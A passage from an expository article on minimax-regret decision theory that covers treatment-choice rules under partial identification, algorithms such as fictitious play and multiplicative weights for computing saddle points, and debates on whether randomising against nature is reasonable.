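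In the example with σ = 1, one non-random rule with A = 0.75 and B = 0.25 treats everyone if X is above 0.635 or between −0.635 and 0, and no one otherwise. This rule minimises maximum regret, but it is bizarre because it treats people after a slightly negative estimate and not after a slightly positive one.

A less arbitrary method uses the late digits of the estimate. The planner follows the sign of X unless the digits from the third decimal place onwards, read as a fraction, exceed 0.866, in which case the planner does the opposite. Those digits are almost evenly spread whatever m is, so this method closely imitates the step rule.

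An irrelevant second measurement works even better. Suppose the trial also records a number Z that is independent of X and standard normal whatever the effects are. The planner can then treat everyone if X + 1.09 · Z is positive, which is the normal rule with Z in place of the random threshold. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* proves that whenever the data have at least two dimensions, some threshold rule based on a weighted sum of the measurements is optimal in its restricted game.

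Noise can therefore help a planner who cannot randomise. If the trial revealed m exactly, such a planner would treat everyone when m is 1 and no one when m is −1, and the largest regret would be 1. With σ = 1, the non-random rules above reduce the largest regret to 0.75.

The theorem does not cover a trial that only counts successes, because individual counts have positive probability, so the trial may not be able to replace the coin. With a continuum of acts, Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets and Purification of Transition Probabilities*, cite an example of a randomised rule that no non-random rule matches act by act. This is less of a problem for the decision maker than it sounds, because non-random rules are still sufficient for statistical decisions with very general sets of acts and any measurable loss, as *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz Theorem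 on Nonrandomized Statistical Decisions* (2006) shows.

### When nature also chooses the trial effect

Assuming that m can take only two values makes the algebra easy, but few planners would believe the assumption. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) lets nature choose m as well. The solution again has two regimes, and calculus gives the boundary between them.

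1. If the planner knew m, Manski's rule would leave a regret of (k² − m²)/2k for m between −k and k. This is largest at m = 0, where it is k/2, so V cannot be lower than k/2 however precise the trial is.
2. Let D(m) be a rule's probability of treatment when the trial effect is m. To keep the regret at k/2 when m is zero, D(0) must be 1/2.
3. Nature must also have no reason to move m slightly away from zero. If the target effect is m + k, the regret is (m + k)(1 − D(m)), whose slope at zero is ½ − k · D′(0). This slope must be zero, so D′(0) must be 1/(2k).
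4. Of all rules, the threshold rule has the steepest D at zero, with a slope of 1/(σ√(2π)). The planner can therefore reach a slope of 1/(2k) only if k is at least σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

If k is below this cut-off, the threshold rule is the unique solution. If k is above it, infinitely many rules are optimal and V is k/2. The restricted game has the same cut-off in the limit as μ approaches zero.

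With k = 2, the rules change over at σ = 1.60. V is 1 for any noise below that level and only about 1.01 at σ = 2, so quadrupling a trial's size to halve its noise from 2 to 1 would lower the largest expected regret by little more than 1%. A planner with σ = 1 who ignored the doubt about volunteers and used the threshold rule anyway would have a largest expected regret of about 1.05, which is only about 5% above V.

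The linear and normal rules carry over with new numbers. For σ = 1, the linear rule now divides the patients when X is between −1.88 and 1.88, and the normal rule treats a share Φ(X/1.24). The step rule does not carry over because it leaves some patients untreated however large the estimate is, so nature could raise the regret without limit by increasing m.

Some non-random rules can still imitate the optimal ones, but Montiel Olea and colleagues consider them unattractive. Among rules that use only X and never lower the share as X rises, every optimal one randomises for some estimates.

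These results assume normally distributed estimates, but estimates from real trials are only approximately normal. Large samples usually justify the approximation, but if k stays fixed as the sample grows, the noise becomes negligible next to k, and far too many rules look equally good in the limit. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, therefore let k shrink at the same rate as the noise. The limit is then the normal problem above, so the planner can use the same formulas with an estimated standard error. They recommend this when sampling noise and doubt about the interval matter about equally. If the sample is so large that only the doubt about the interval matters, they recommend putting the estimate directly into Manski's formula.

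### Choosing among the optimal rules

Statisticians often narrow down a set of rules by discarding any that another rule dominates. When the trial effect is the target effect (k = 0), this leaves only threshold rules, as Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956. When the sign of the target effect stays in doubt, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule is dominated. If the target effect could be positive or negative at a trial effect m, a dominating rule would have to treat at least as often as the original in case the effect is positive, and at most as often in case it is negative. The two rules would therefore have the same probability of treatment at every such m, which for normally distributed data is possible only if they are the same rule.

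Yet the optimal rules are not equally sensible. Suppose k = 2 and the trial effect is exactly 2, so that the treatment cannot do harm on average. The normal rule still leaves an average of 10.5% of patients untreated, however precise the trial is. The linear rule approaches Manski's rule as the noise vanishes, so it treats everyone in the limit. Minimax regret does not separate the two because it compares rules only by their regret in the worst case, which is at m = 0.

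Among the optimal rules, Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the one that divides the patients over the narrowest range of estimates. They prove that this is the linear rule, at least among rules that treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically and raise the share most steeply near zero. The linear rule divides the patients only if the interval from X − k to X + k contains zero. For many values of k and σ, its largest regret is also lower than the normal rule's at every trial effect except zero, where the two are equal.

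The linear rule also shows how much doubt a result can survive. Suppose a planner has an estimate from non-experimental data and worries that some unmeasured difference between treated and untreated people has biased it. A cautious test is whether the bias could reverse the sign, which it can if k exceeds the estimate. The minimax-regret planner treats everyone up to a larger bias:

| Estimate | Bias that could reverse the sign | Bias at which the planner stops treating everyone |
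|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 |

The difference is greatest for small estimates, where sampling noise already makes the threshold rule cautious enough. Under the normal rule, the planner would stop treating everyone at 1.25 standard errors, whatever the estimate.

When there are several trials, these rules can ignore a precise estimate. A government wants to predict a policy's effect at home from estimates in other countries, and assumes that effects in two countries differ by at most 2.5 times the distance between the countries' characteristics. In one case that Montiel Olea and colleagues work through, the nearest country is at distance 7.5 and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. Another country is at distance 7.9 with a standard error of only 2.4. The nearest country's possible bias is 2.5 × 7.5 = 18.75, far above the cut-off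 of 1.25 × 3.9, or about 4.9, so both the linear and the normal rule use that country's estimate alone. Few analysts would be happy to ignore a more precise estimate from a country that is almost as close. The rules do so because, again, only the worst case counts. When all the foreign effects are zero, the nearest country alone determines how large the effect at home could be.

### How many patients are enough?

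If the trial population is the target population, data can settle which treatment is better, and the exact minimax-regret rule is simple even for small samples. Suppose each patient's outcome is a success or a failure, and the planner knows nothing about the two success rates. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, shows that the optimal rule is often close to choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, but it can differ clearly from this in small samples and under some trial designs.

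If half the patients get each treatment, the optimal rule is to choose the treatment with more successes, and to toss a coin if they tie. If a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, the groups may be unequal, and the rule uses points instead of successes. Each success is a point for the treatment the patient got, and each failure is a point for the other treatment. Suppose the new treatment succeeds in six of nine patients and the old one in the only patient who gets it. The old treatment has the higher success rate, but the new one wins by six points to four.

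Each patient adds a point for the better treatment with probability q, and in the worst case the two success rates are q and 1 − q. The regret from choosing wrongly is then 2q − 1, so with one patient the largest expected regret is the maximum of (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is 1/8 at q = 3/4. A second patient, like every even-numbered one, does not lower it, because the extra point can at most produce a tie. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Schlag (2006), in *ELEVEN*, finds that 11 tests are enough to keep the largest expected regret below 5%. The method turns each outcome into a success or a failure by tossing a coin whose chance of success equals the outcome.

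Suppose the trial can reach only a share p of the target population, and nothing is known about how the rest would respond. The missing people could all benefit or all suffer, so the effect in the target population can lie up to 1 − p on either side of p times the trial effect. Stoye (2007) solves this case exactly in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*. If the sample is small enough for the given p, the planner ignores the missing people and counts points as before. With a larger sample, the planner randomises between counting points and applying Manski's formula to the trial results. If p is 1/2 or less, the planner uses only Manski's formula.

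With 11 patients, the planner can ignore the missing people if they make up at most about 27% of the population. The limit falls to 11% with 101 patients and to just under 4% with 1,001.

Once the planner starts to use Manski's formula, V reaches its floor of (1 − p)/2, and adding patients does not lower it further. If the trial misses 10% of the population, the floor is 5%, and Stoye's formulas imply that reaching it takes 127 patients. A trial that missed nobody would need only 11 to guarantee 5%. If half the population is missing, the largest expected regret is 25% for any trial with at least one patient.

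## How are saddle points computed?

The pair of linear programs gives an exact saddle point when the regret table fits in a computer's memory. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues cite a solver whose running time grows roughly as (1 + I + J)^2.055 for I acts and J states, so doubling both roughly quadruples the running time. But many tables are too large to write down. In a trial that gives each of two treatments to 300 patients, a pure decision rule assigns a treatment to each of 90,601 possible results. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, count about 10^13,636 such rules, even after using a symmetry to halve the number of results that need a decision.

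The methods for problems of this size need only a way to find one player's best reply to a given mixture by the other, not the full table. Finding that reply can be easy even when there are far too many pure strategies to list. In the trial, if nature mixes over pairs of success rates, Bayes' rule gives the expected success rate of each treatment for each possible result, and the planner's best reply is to choose the treatment with the higher rate. This takes 90,601 comparisons, which a computer does almost instantly.

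### How two bounds certify an answer

Like the failed guesses in the repair example, any mixture x for the decision maker and any mixture y for nature put bounds on V:

min over a of R(a, y) ≤ V ≤ max over s of R(x, s)

Each bound requires computing one best reply, and the difference between the bounds is the duality gap. If the gap is 0.01, the largest expected regret of x is at most 0.01 above V, so no other strategy can lower it by more than 0.01. Statisticians call a strategy ε-minimax if its largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum. The two bounds prove that x is ε-minimax, with ε equal to the gap, even if nobody knows V or trusts the method that produced x.

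A small gap guarantees that a strategy's largest expected regret is close to V, but the strategy may still differ greatly from the exact solution. Suppose an expert will inspect the ladder for a fee of 1.6, just below 18/11. The only minimax-regret strategy is then to have it inspected with probability 1, and V is 1.6. Throwing the ladder away with probability 9/11 and otherwise using it has a largest expected regret of 1.636, which is within 0.04 of V, even though this strategy never has the ladder inspected.

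### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest of these methods in 1951. The players imagine playing many rounds, and in each round, each player responds to the other's choices so far, treating the share of rounds in which a strategy has appeared as its probability.

1. Start the decision maker's record with any act.
2. Add to nature's record the state with the highest expected regret against the decision maker's record.
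3. Compute both bounds from the two records, and stop if the gap between the best bounds found so far is small enough.
4. Otherwise, add to the decision maker's record the act with the lowest expected regret against nature's record, and return to step 2.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that both bounds converge to V in every finite zero-sum game.

In the ladder example, let the person begin by throwing the ladder away, and let a player who is indifferent repeat their last choice. Nature replies with a sound ladder, the person then uses it, nature replies with a defective one, and so on:

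| Round | Thrown away / used | Sound / defective | Current bounds | Best bounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 and 4.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 0.667 and 1.667 | 1 and 1.667 |
| 10 | 9 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 1.2 and 1.667 |
| 22 | 21 / 1 | 18 / 4 | 1.636 and 1.909 | 1.636 and 1.667 |
| 28 | 23 / 5 | 23 / 5 | 1.607 and 1.643 | 1.636 and 1.643 |
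| 33 | 27 / 6 | 23 / 10 | 1.394 and 1.636 | 1.636 and 1.636 |

After round 22, nature's record is 4 defective ladders out of 22, which is exactly its saddle-point mixture. After round 33, the person's record is 27 out of 33, or 9/11. The best bounds then meet at 18/11, which proves that both mixtures are optimal. The mixtures can come from different rounds because any minimax-regret strategy forms a saddle point with any worst-case distribution.

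Reaching the exact answer like this depends on luck and small whole numbers, and the records don't stay there. By round 55, the person has thrown the ladder away 49 times, and the largest expected regret of their record is back up to 1.78. Guggenberger and Huang therefore recommend keeping the best strategy found in any round, which may not be the last one.

The rate at which the gap closes has been hard to determine. Robinson proved only that after t rounds the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a table with m rows and n columns. Under this bound, cutting the gap to a tenth in a ten-by-ten table could take 10^18 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which would need only 100 times as many.

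Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Their table is a regret table with n acts and n states, where each act has a regret of 1 in its own state and 0 in all the others. If the players break ties in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). If they break ties in a fixed order, the gap for the same table shrinks at Karlin's rate.

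Fictitious play can converge slowly even when ties play almost no part. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first round in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the polynomial rate can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With 76 strategies each, k is 8, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 100 million times as many rounds. These are general zero-sum games built to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs on an ordinary regret table.

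Part of the trouble is overshooting, which is visible in the ladder run. If the players adjust continuously instead of in rounds, the gap shrinks as 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts this result, which is due to Harris (1998).

### Multiplicative weights

Fictitious play always replies with a single act, even if another is almost as good. The multiplicative-weights method instead shifts the probabilities a little at a time. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied it to finite zero-sum games in 1999, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applied it to statistical decisions. Suppose there are I acts, no regret exceeds M, and the decision maker wants an error of at most ε.

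1. Give every act a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get a mixture, and find the state in which its expected regret is largest.
3. Multiply each act's weight by exp(−η · r), where r is its regret in that state and η = ε/M².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T = 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up. The answer is the average of the mixtures from all the rounds.

Unlike fictitious play, this method has a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. After T rounds, the average mixture is ε-minimax, and nature's replies, each given probability 1/T, form a worst-case distribution to within ε.

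The proof rests on a standard fact about these weights. Whatever states nature picks, the decision maker's average regret over the T rounds exceeds that of the best single act in hindsight by at most

ηM²/2 + ln(I)/(ηT)

With the values above, each term is at most ε/2. Nature always picks the worst state for the current mixture, so the decision maker's average regret over the rounds is at least the largest expected regret of the average mixture. The average regret of the best single act against nature's replies is a lower bound on V. The largest expected regret of the average mixture is therefore at most V + ε.

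For the ladder, M is 9, and T is 11,229 rounds for an error of 0.1. In the first round, the person gives each act a probability of 1/2 and a defective ladder is the worst state, so the probability of using the ladder falls to 0.497. Fictitious play takes only 33 rounds, far fewer than T, but T is only the number that suffices for every problem with the same I and M. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that one can compute the two bounds along the way and stop once the gap between them is below ε.

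T grows only with the logarithm of the number of acts. With a million decision rules, regrets of at most 1 and an error of 0.05, T is 11,053. Finding the best single rule by brute force would require computing the worst case of all million. Each round still needs the regret of every rule in the one state that nature picked, but that is usually much easier than searching for the worst state. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also cite a lower limit for methods that learn about the problem only through worst-case regrets and their slopes. Unless ε is very small, such methods need on the order of M²/ε² rounds, so multiplicative weights are within a factor of ln(I) of the best possible.

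### Growing a small table

Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016) apply McMahan and colleagues' double-oracle method to regret in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*. The method combines best replies with exact solutions, starting with a table of one act and one state.

1. Solve the small table exactly by linear programming.
2. Find each player's best reply to the other's solution among all strategies, including those outside the table.
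3. If neither reply is new, stop. Otherwise, add the new ones to the table and return to step 1.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching to an act or state outside the table, so the table's solution is a saddle point of the whole game. In a finite game the method must stop, because at worst it adds every act and state.

The ladder with the option of strapping it up takes four steps:

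| Acts in the table | States in the table | New replies | Bounds on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away | Defective | Sound | 0 and 2 |
| Throw away | Both | Use | 0 and 2 |
| Throw away, use | Both | Strap up | 1.36 and 1.64 |
| All three | Both | None | 1.5 and 1.5 |

In this example, the table grew to its full size. If the person could also have the ladder inspected for 0.5, the third step would add inspection instead, and the method would stop without ever adding the strap. The hope in a large problem is that most strategies can be left out in the same way.

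### Why randomising can make a problem easier

In a large family of problems, the best mixture is easier to find than the best single act, even though there are infinitely many mixtures. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2018) studies problems of choosing a set of items at the lowest total cost, such as the road segments that make up a route, when the costs are uncertain. Either each cost lies in its own known interval, or there is a finite list of scenarios, each of which fixes all the costs.

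When costs are known, a computer can find the shortest route in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Finding the single route with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the single choice with the smallest maximum regret is also NP-hard for most other problems of this kind that are easy with known costs, including spanning trees and assignments. One exception is picking a given number of items from a list, which remains easy when the costs lie in intervals but becomes NP-hard with only two scenarios.

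Mastin and colleagues prove that if the problem with known costs is solvable in polynomial time, so is the minimax-regret problem with randomisation, for both kinds of uncertainty. The key is that the expected cost of a mixture depends only on the probability p(e) that each item e is in the chosen set. A huge list of probabilities, one per route, shrinks to one number per road segment. With scenarios, the problem becomes

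minimise v, subject to

[ sum over e of c(e, s) · p(e) ] − (lowest possible cost in s) ≤ v, for every scenario s

where the p(e) must come from some mixture of feasible sets. A decision maker who cannot randomise faces the same problem with every p(e) equal to 0 or 1. That whole-number restriction is what makes the problem hard. Dropping it leaves a linear program, the linear relaxation of the original. A computer can solve this program without listing the routes, because checking whether the p(e) come from a mixture reduces to shortest-route problems with known costs. It can then recover a mixture of a manageable number of routes.

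With intervals, nature has infinitely many cost combinations to choose from, but its best reply is also an ordinary shortest-route problem. Nature picks a rival route, sets the costs on it to their minimum and sets all other costs to their maximum. The most damaging rival is the cheapest route when each segment costs

lowest cost + p(e) × (highest cost − lowest cost)

Gilbert and Spanjaard give an example in which a person must choose one of two items, such as two roads. The first costs between 5 and 10, and the second between 7 and 12. The maximum regret is 3 for always taking the first and 7 for always taking the second. The minimax-regret mixture takes the first with probability 0.7, for an expected regret of at most 2.1. The adjusted costs are then 5 + 0.7 × 5 and 7 + 0.3 × 5, both 8.5, so nature is indifferent between the two rivals.

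Randomising can reduce the maximum regret by at most a factor of 2 when costs lie in intervals, and by at most a factor of k when there are k scenarios. The table with ones on the diagonal, from the first counterexample to Karlin, reaches the factor of k. Any single act in it has a maximum regret of 1, while choosing among all k acts with equal probability reduces the expected regret to 1/k.

The result fails if the costs can range over an arbitrary convex set, for example because a delay on one road means less traffic on another. Mastin and colleagues prove that even computing the largest expected regret of a given mixture is then NP-hard. With separate intervals, nature can pick a rival and then set each cost independently. When the costs are linked, it has to choose the rival and the costs together, and some links make this as hard as finding a path that visits every point of a network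 exactly once.

A polynomial-time guarantee is also a poor guide to speed in practice. Gilbert and Spanjaard tested the double-oracle method, which has no such guarantee, on road networks of New York and the San Francisco Bay Area with 264,346 and 321,270 junctions. They let each cost vary by up to 10% in either direction. The method was twice as fast as solving a standard linear program for New York and nine times as fast for San Francisco. It was also 2.5 to 5 times as fast as two versions of Mastin and colleagues' program. The standard program was faster on artificial layered networks, where every route has the same number of segments. Many more routes are worth considering in those networks, so the double-oracle method has to work with a larger table.

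### Computing treatment rules

Guggenberger and Huang use fictitious play for trials in which each treatment either succeeds or fails. The exact rule is known when the two groups are the same size, but nobody has a general formula for groups of different sizes. Guggenberger and Huang let nature choose each success rate from a grid in steps of 0.001, which gives about a million states. They find nature's best reply by checking every state, and the planner's by Bayes' rule.

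Guggenberger and Huang also change the weight of new replies. In Brown's method, the reply in round n gets a weight of 1/n. They use (5 + n)^(−0.7), which in round 2,000 is about 0.5% instead of 0.05%, so early mistakes fade from the records sooner. With 200 patients per treatment, V is 0.850%. The largest regret after 2,000 rounds is 0.850% with the new weights and 0.863% with the old ones.

The starting rule in these tests picks the treatment with the higher success rate and breaks most ties without a coin:

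| Patients on each treatment | Largest regret at the start | After 2,000 rounds | Bounds on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 7.03% | 5.43% | 5.422% and 5.431% |
| 10 and 20 | 3.76% | 3.27% | 3.2726% and 3.2727% |
| 10 and 110 | 3.50% | 2.76% | 2.750% and 2.758% |
| 100 and 200 | 1.09% | 1.04% | 1.031% and 1.040% |

With five patients per treatment, the starting rule differs from the exact one only after ties, but this difference raises the largest regret by 1.6 percentage points. The improvement is larger when the planner has prior knowledge. If the second treatment's success rate is known to be between 0.9 and 1.2 times the first's, the method cuts the largest regret at the same sample size from 5.9% to 3.6%. The computed rule still chooses the treatment with the higher observed success rate, but after a tie it favours the second treatment, choosing it for certain if nobody recovered and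 with probability 0.53 if everybody did.

The method guarantees that the largest regret converges to V for the grid, which converges to the true V as the grid becomes finer. There is no guarantee of how many rounds this takes, so the planner has to rely on the bounds, which can be pessimistic. With 300 patients per treatment, the largest regret of the rule found in 51 minutes almost exactly matches the known V of 0.694%, but the bounds from the last round are still 0.027 percentage points apart, or about 4% of V. The lower bound lags because it depends on nature's record, and the method can find a good rule before that record gives a good worst-case distribution.

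The bounds also apply only to the grid. With five patients each, the upper bound is 5.43086%, slightly below the exact V of 5.43089%, because nature can do better by choosing success rates between the grid points. The difference is negligible here, but a coarse grid could understate a rule's maximum regret.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues test multiplicative weights on the trial with volunteers, with k = 2 and σ = 1, for which V is 1. They mix 500 threshold rules, with thresholds spaced evenly between −2 and 2, and set an error tolerance of 0.1. The method takes 7,953 rounds and about 30 seconds, and gives an upper bound of 1.0033, so the error is at most 0.0033, a thirtieth of the tolerance. In the version where the trial effect is either 0.5 or −0.5, the method gives 0.9377, and the exact value is 0.9375.

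A comparison by Guggenberger and Huang shows how cautious the guarantee is. Multiplicative weights would need 3.4 billion rounds to guarantee an error of 0.009 percentage points on their grid, and after 2,000 rounds the general formula guarantees only an error of about 12 percentage points. In all their trials with unequal groups, fictitious play reached 0.009 percentage points in 2,000 rounds, according to its bounds. This compares a worst-case guarantee with results on particular problems, so it does not show that multiplicative weights would do badly. They do have a practical drawback here, because if nature is the player with the weights, it gives positive probability to all of the million states, and the planner's best reply has to account for every one. In fictitious play, nature's record contained only about 100 states.

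In harder problems, finding nature's best reply takes most of the time. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues apply their method to a programme in Bangladesh that teaches rural families to receive money from relatives in Dhaka by mobile phone. A planner can test the programme in one of three districts and will then adopt it in other districts if the estimated effect there is positive. The method chooses Pabna as the test site with a probability close to 1 when only the district most similar to Pabna matters, and about 0.6 when all 38 other districts matter.

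In the case with 38 districts, each search for nature's best reply took over a second. Half an hour of computing guarantees an error ε of at most 0.113 percentage points. Because the number of rounds grows with 1/ε², halving the error takes four times as long, and ten hours reduce it to 0.025 percentage points.

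## Is it reasonable to randomise against nature?

A person who follows the minimax-regret strategy for the ladder uses it with probability 2/11 and otherwise throws it away, whatever they suspect about its condition. Randomising like this might be sensible against a cunning opponent, but no opponent chooses the ladder's condition.

### An opponent nobody believes in

Savage had heard the objection that using the minimax regret rule amounts to assuming that nature is malevolent. He blamed the habit of treating the decision problem as identical to the game it resembles mathematically. The rule gives the same mixture whether an enemy, a careless manufacturer or chance determined the state, and a decision maker can want a guarantee that covers every state without expecting the worst one.

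The guarantee can mean a much higher expected regret, though. If the person thinks that only one such ladder in a hundred is defective, using the ladder has an expected regret of 0.09, against 1.64 for the minimax-regret mixture.

Savage gave a sharper example, an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting brings a regret of $5 if the engines survive, and refusing brings the same regret if they become obsolete. Anyone following the rule should therefore toss a fair coin, however likely they think obsolescence is. Savage expected his readers in 1954 to regard a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. Someone 99% sure that the engines would survive would expect to lose $4.90 by accepting and $2.45 by tossing the coin, but nothing by refusing.

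Savage concluded that he could not defend the rule categorically, and defended it only for problems where V is small compared with the regret that other serious options could bring in states that common sense does not rule out. If a friend with a tip from a broker recommends a different act, the decision maker can answer that their own choice has an expected regret of at most V, and the friend cannot say the same of the recommended act. Savage would sometimes stick to the rule even when his own probabilities favoured the friend's act, because he thought such probabilities were often too vague to rely on. In his view, V is small mainly when information is cheap. It is not small in the bet on engines, where no data are available and V is half the stake.

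Savage also describes a maker of paper napkins who can test the product cheaply but cannot find out how the public will react to its quality. Applying the minimax rule to both unknowns would put the manufacturer out of business. Savage thought that people in this position do, and must, use their own probabilities for the public's reaction and keep the minimax rule for the product.

Even when V is small, the minimax-regret rule can be a poor choice, as an example attributed to Herman Rubin shows. In the Hodges–Lehmann coin problem with 100,000 tosses, the rule estimates the probability of heads, p, by moving the observed proportion slightly towards 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, the rule's expected regret is 0.6% lower than that of the plain proportion. Once p is more than 0.04 away from 1/2, the plain proportion does better, and at p = 0.8 its expected regret is 36% lower. Savage calculates that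 nobody should prefer the minimax-regret rule unless they are at least 84% sure that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

In the 1971 preface to his second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". Of his earlier defences of them, the one that has held up best concerns groups and doesn't involve nature. Suppose several people must act together, and let each "state" be the opinion of one of them. The regret of an act is then what that member thinks the group gives up by choosing it, and the minimax rule keeps the most dissatisfied member's regret as low as possible. Two walkers who disagree about which branch of a fork leads home may well toss a coin without thinking that anyone is hostile. Savage saw two weaknesses in this defence. An opinion counts the same however many members hold it, and members might gain by misreporting their beliefs.

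### What nature knows when the coin lands

Mixing helps only if the state cannot depend on the outcome of the random draw. Mastin and colleagues distinguish several kinds of adversary by what they know when they move. For the ladder, the order of moves matters as follows:

| Order of moves | Person's best strategy | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nature sees the act, then picks the state | Throw it away | 2 |
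| Nature sees the person's probabilities but not the draw, then picks the state | Throw it away with probability 9/11 | 18/11 |
| The person sees nature's probabilities but not the state, then picks an act | Either act | 18/11 |
| The person sees the state, then picks an act | The best act in that state | 0 |

The two middle rows are equal by the minimax theorem. In the top row, nature answers each act with its worst state, so a mixture has the average of the acts' largest regrets. For the old saddle-point mixture, this average is

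9/11 × 2 + 2/11 × 9 = 36/11, or about 3.27

which is worse than throwing the ladder away for certain. As *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* puts it, letting nature move after the draw removes any incentive to randomise.

A ladder is sound or defective before anyone draws a random number, so the second row applies. That row can also apply to a real opponent. Mastin and colleagues mention work on placing security guards, in which an attacker learns how often the guards protect each target but not where they will be on a given day.

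### Raiffa's coin

Even when the state is fixed in advance, people can disagree about whether a coin toss removes their uncertainty. The argument goes back to an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays 1 if the person correctly names the colour of the ball drawn. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but strictly prefer the urn with the known mix.

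Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin makes this preference pointless. Someone can toss a coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. Whichever ball comes out, the chance of winning is 1/2, as with the known urn. Expected regret in the regret game follows the same reasoning, since one fixes the state first and then averages over the random choice of action.

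Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three gaps in Raiffa's argument:

- It assumes that the person evaluates the toss separately for each colour of ball. They could equally well evaluate it for each side of the coin. After heads they hold a bet on red from an unknown urn, after tails a bet on black from the same urn, and the uncertainty is still there.
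- It assumes that the person may choose the colour. In Ellsberg's comparisons between the urns, the colour was already fixed.
- It assumes that the person will abide by the toss. Someone who slightly prefers red may not bet on black when the coin tells them to.

To deal with the first gap, Saito's model gives each person a number δ between 0 and 1, the strength of their belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. The value of a mixture is

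δ × (worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the worst cases)

Suppose a cautious person thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on either colour is worth 0.3 to them, since that is its lowest chance of winning. Raiffa's coin is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), which is 0.5 for a person who fully accepts the argument (δ = 1) and 0.3 for one who rejects it (δ = 0).

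Applying the same weighting to regret gives the saddle-point mixture for the ladder a score of 18/11 × δ + 36/11 × (1 − δ), while throwing the ladder away for certain scores 2. The mixture is better only if δ is above 7/9, so the case for randomising over the ladder needs a fairly firm belief in Raiffa's argument. For the even-money bet, any δ above zero is enough, because both acts have the same largest regret and the average of their worst cases is no higher than either one.

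In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), nature picks a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions, before the person moves, and then picks one distribution from that set afterwards. Suppose the share of red lies between 0.3 and 0.5 in one scenario and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the other. In the first, a bet on red is worth 0.3 and a bet on black 0.5, so the coin is worth 0.4. By symmetry, it is also worth 0.4 in the second. Randomising protects the person against nature's choice of scenario but not against its choice of distribution within the scenario.

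Other models give less support to randomising. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that a coin toss before the state is realised may hedge only until the coin lands, leaving the person as exposed as ever afterwards. In the model of *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), such a toss never helps, and it can hurt if the person would view the uncertainty differently for each of the two options.

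Experiments suggest that people are divided on this. Many laboratories pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision, and that random choice can serve as Raiffa's coin. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects, those who dislike unknown probabilities, treated their decisions as one combined problem, while the other half took each decision separately. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, built an experiment around Raiffa's hedge and found that many subjects did not fully understand the problem. Further explanation moved their choices closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict, which Kuzmics and colleagues take as evidence that people find such behaviour reasonable on reflection. Neither result settles what a person ought to do, but they make it hard to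 dismiss ambiguity aversion as a mistake that Raiffa's argument would correct.

Saito's third gap, about abiding by the toss, is also a problem for the regret game. Suppose the draw selects the ladder. The person still faces the same two acts and the same two states, so if they apply the criterion again, they will have to draw again. Randomising therefore works only for someone who will treat the first draw as final. The problem disappears when the act itself can be divided. A planner who treats 3/4 of the patients has no draw to abide by, because the averaging is over patients rather than the outcomes of a draw.

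### Regret before the data and after them

A similar problem of commitment arises with data. A decision maker can choose a whole decision rule before seeing any data, or wait for the data and then minimise the largest expected regret that is still possible. The two procedures lead to the same choices for a Bayesian with a single prior, but usually not for someone guarding against many priors.

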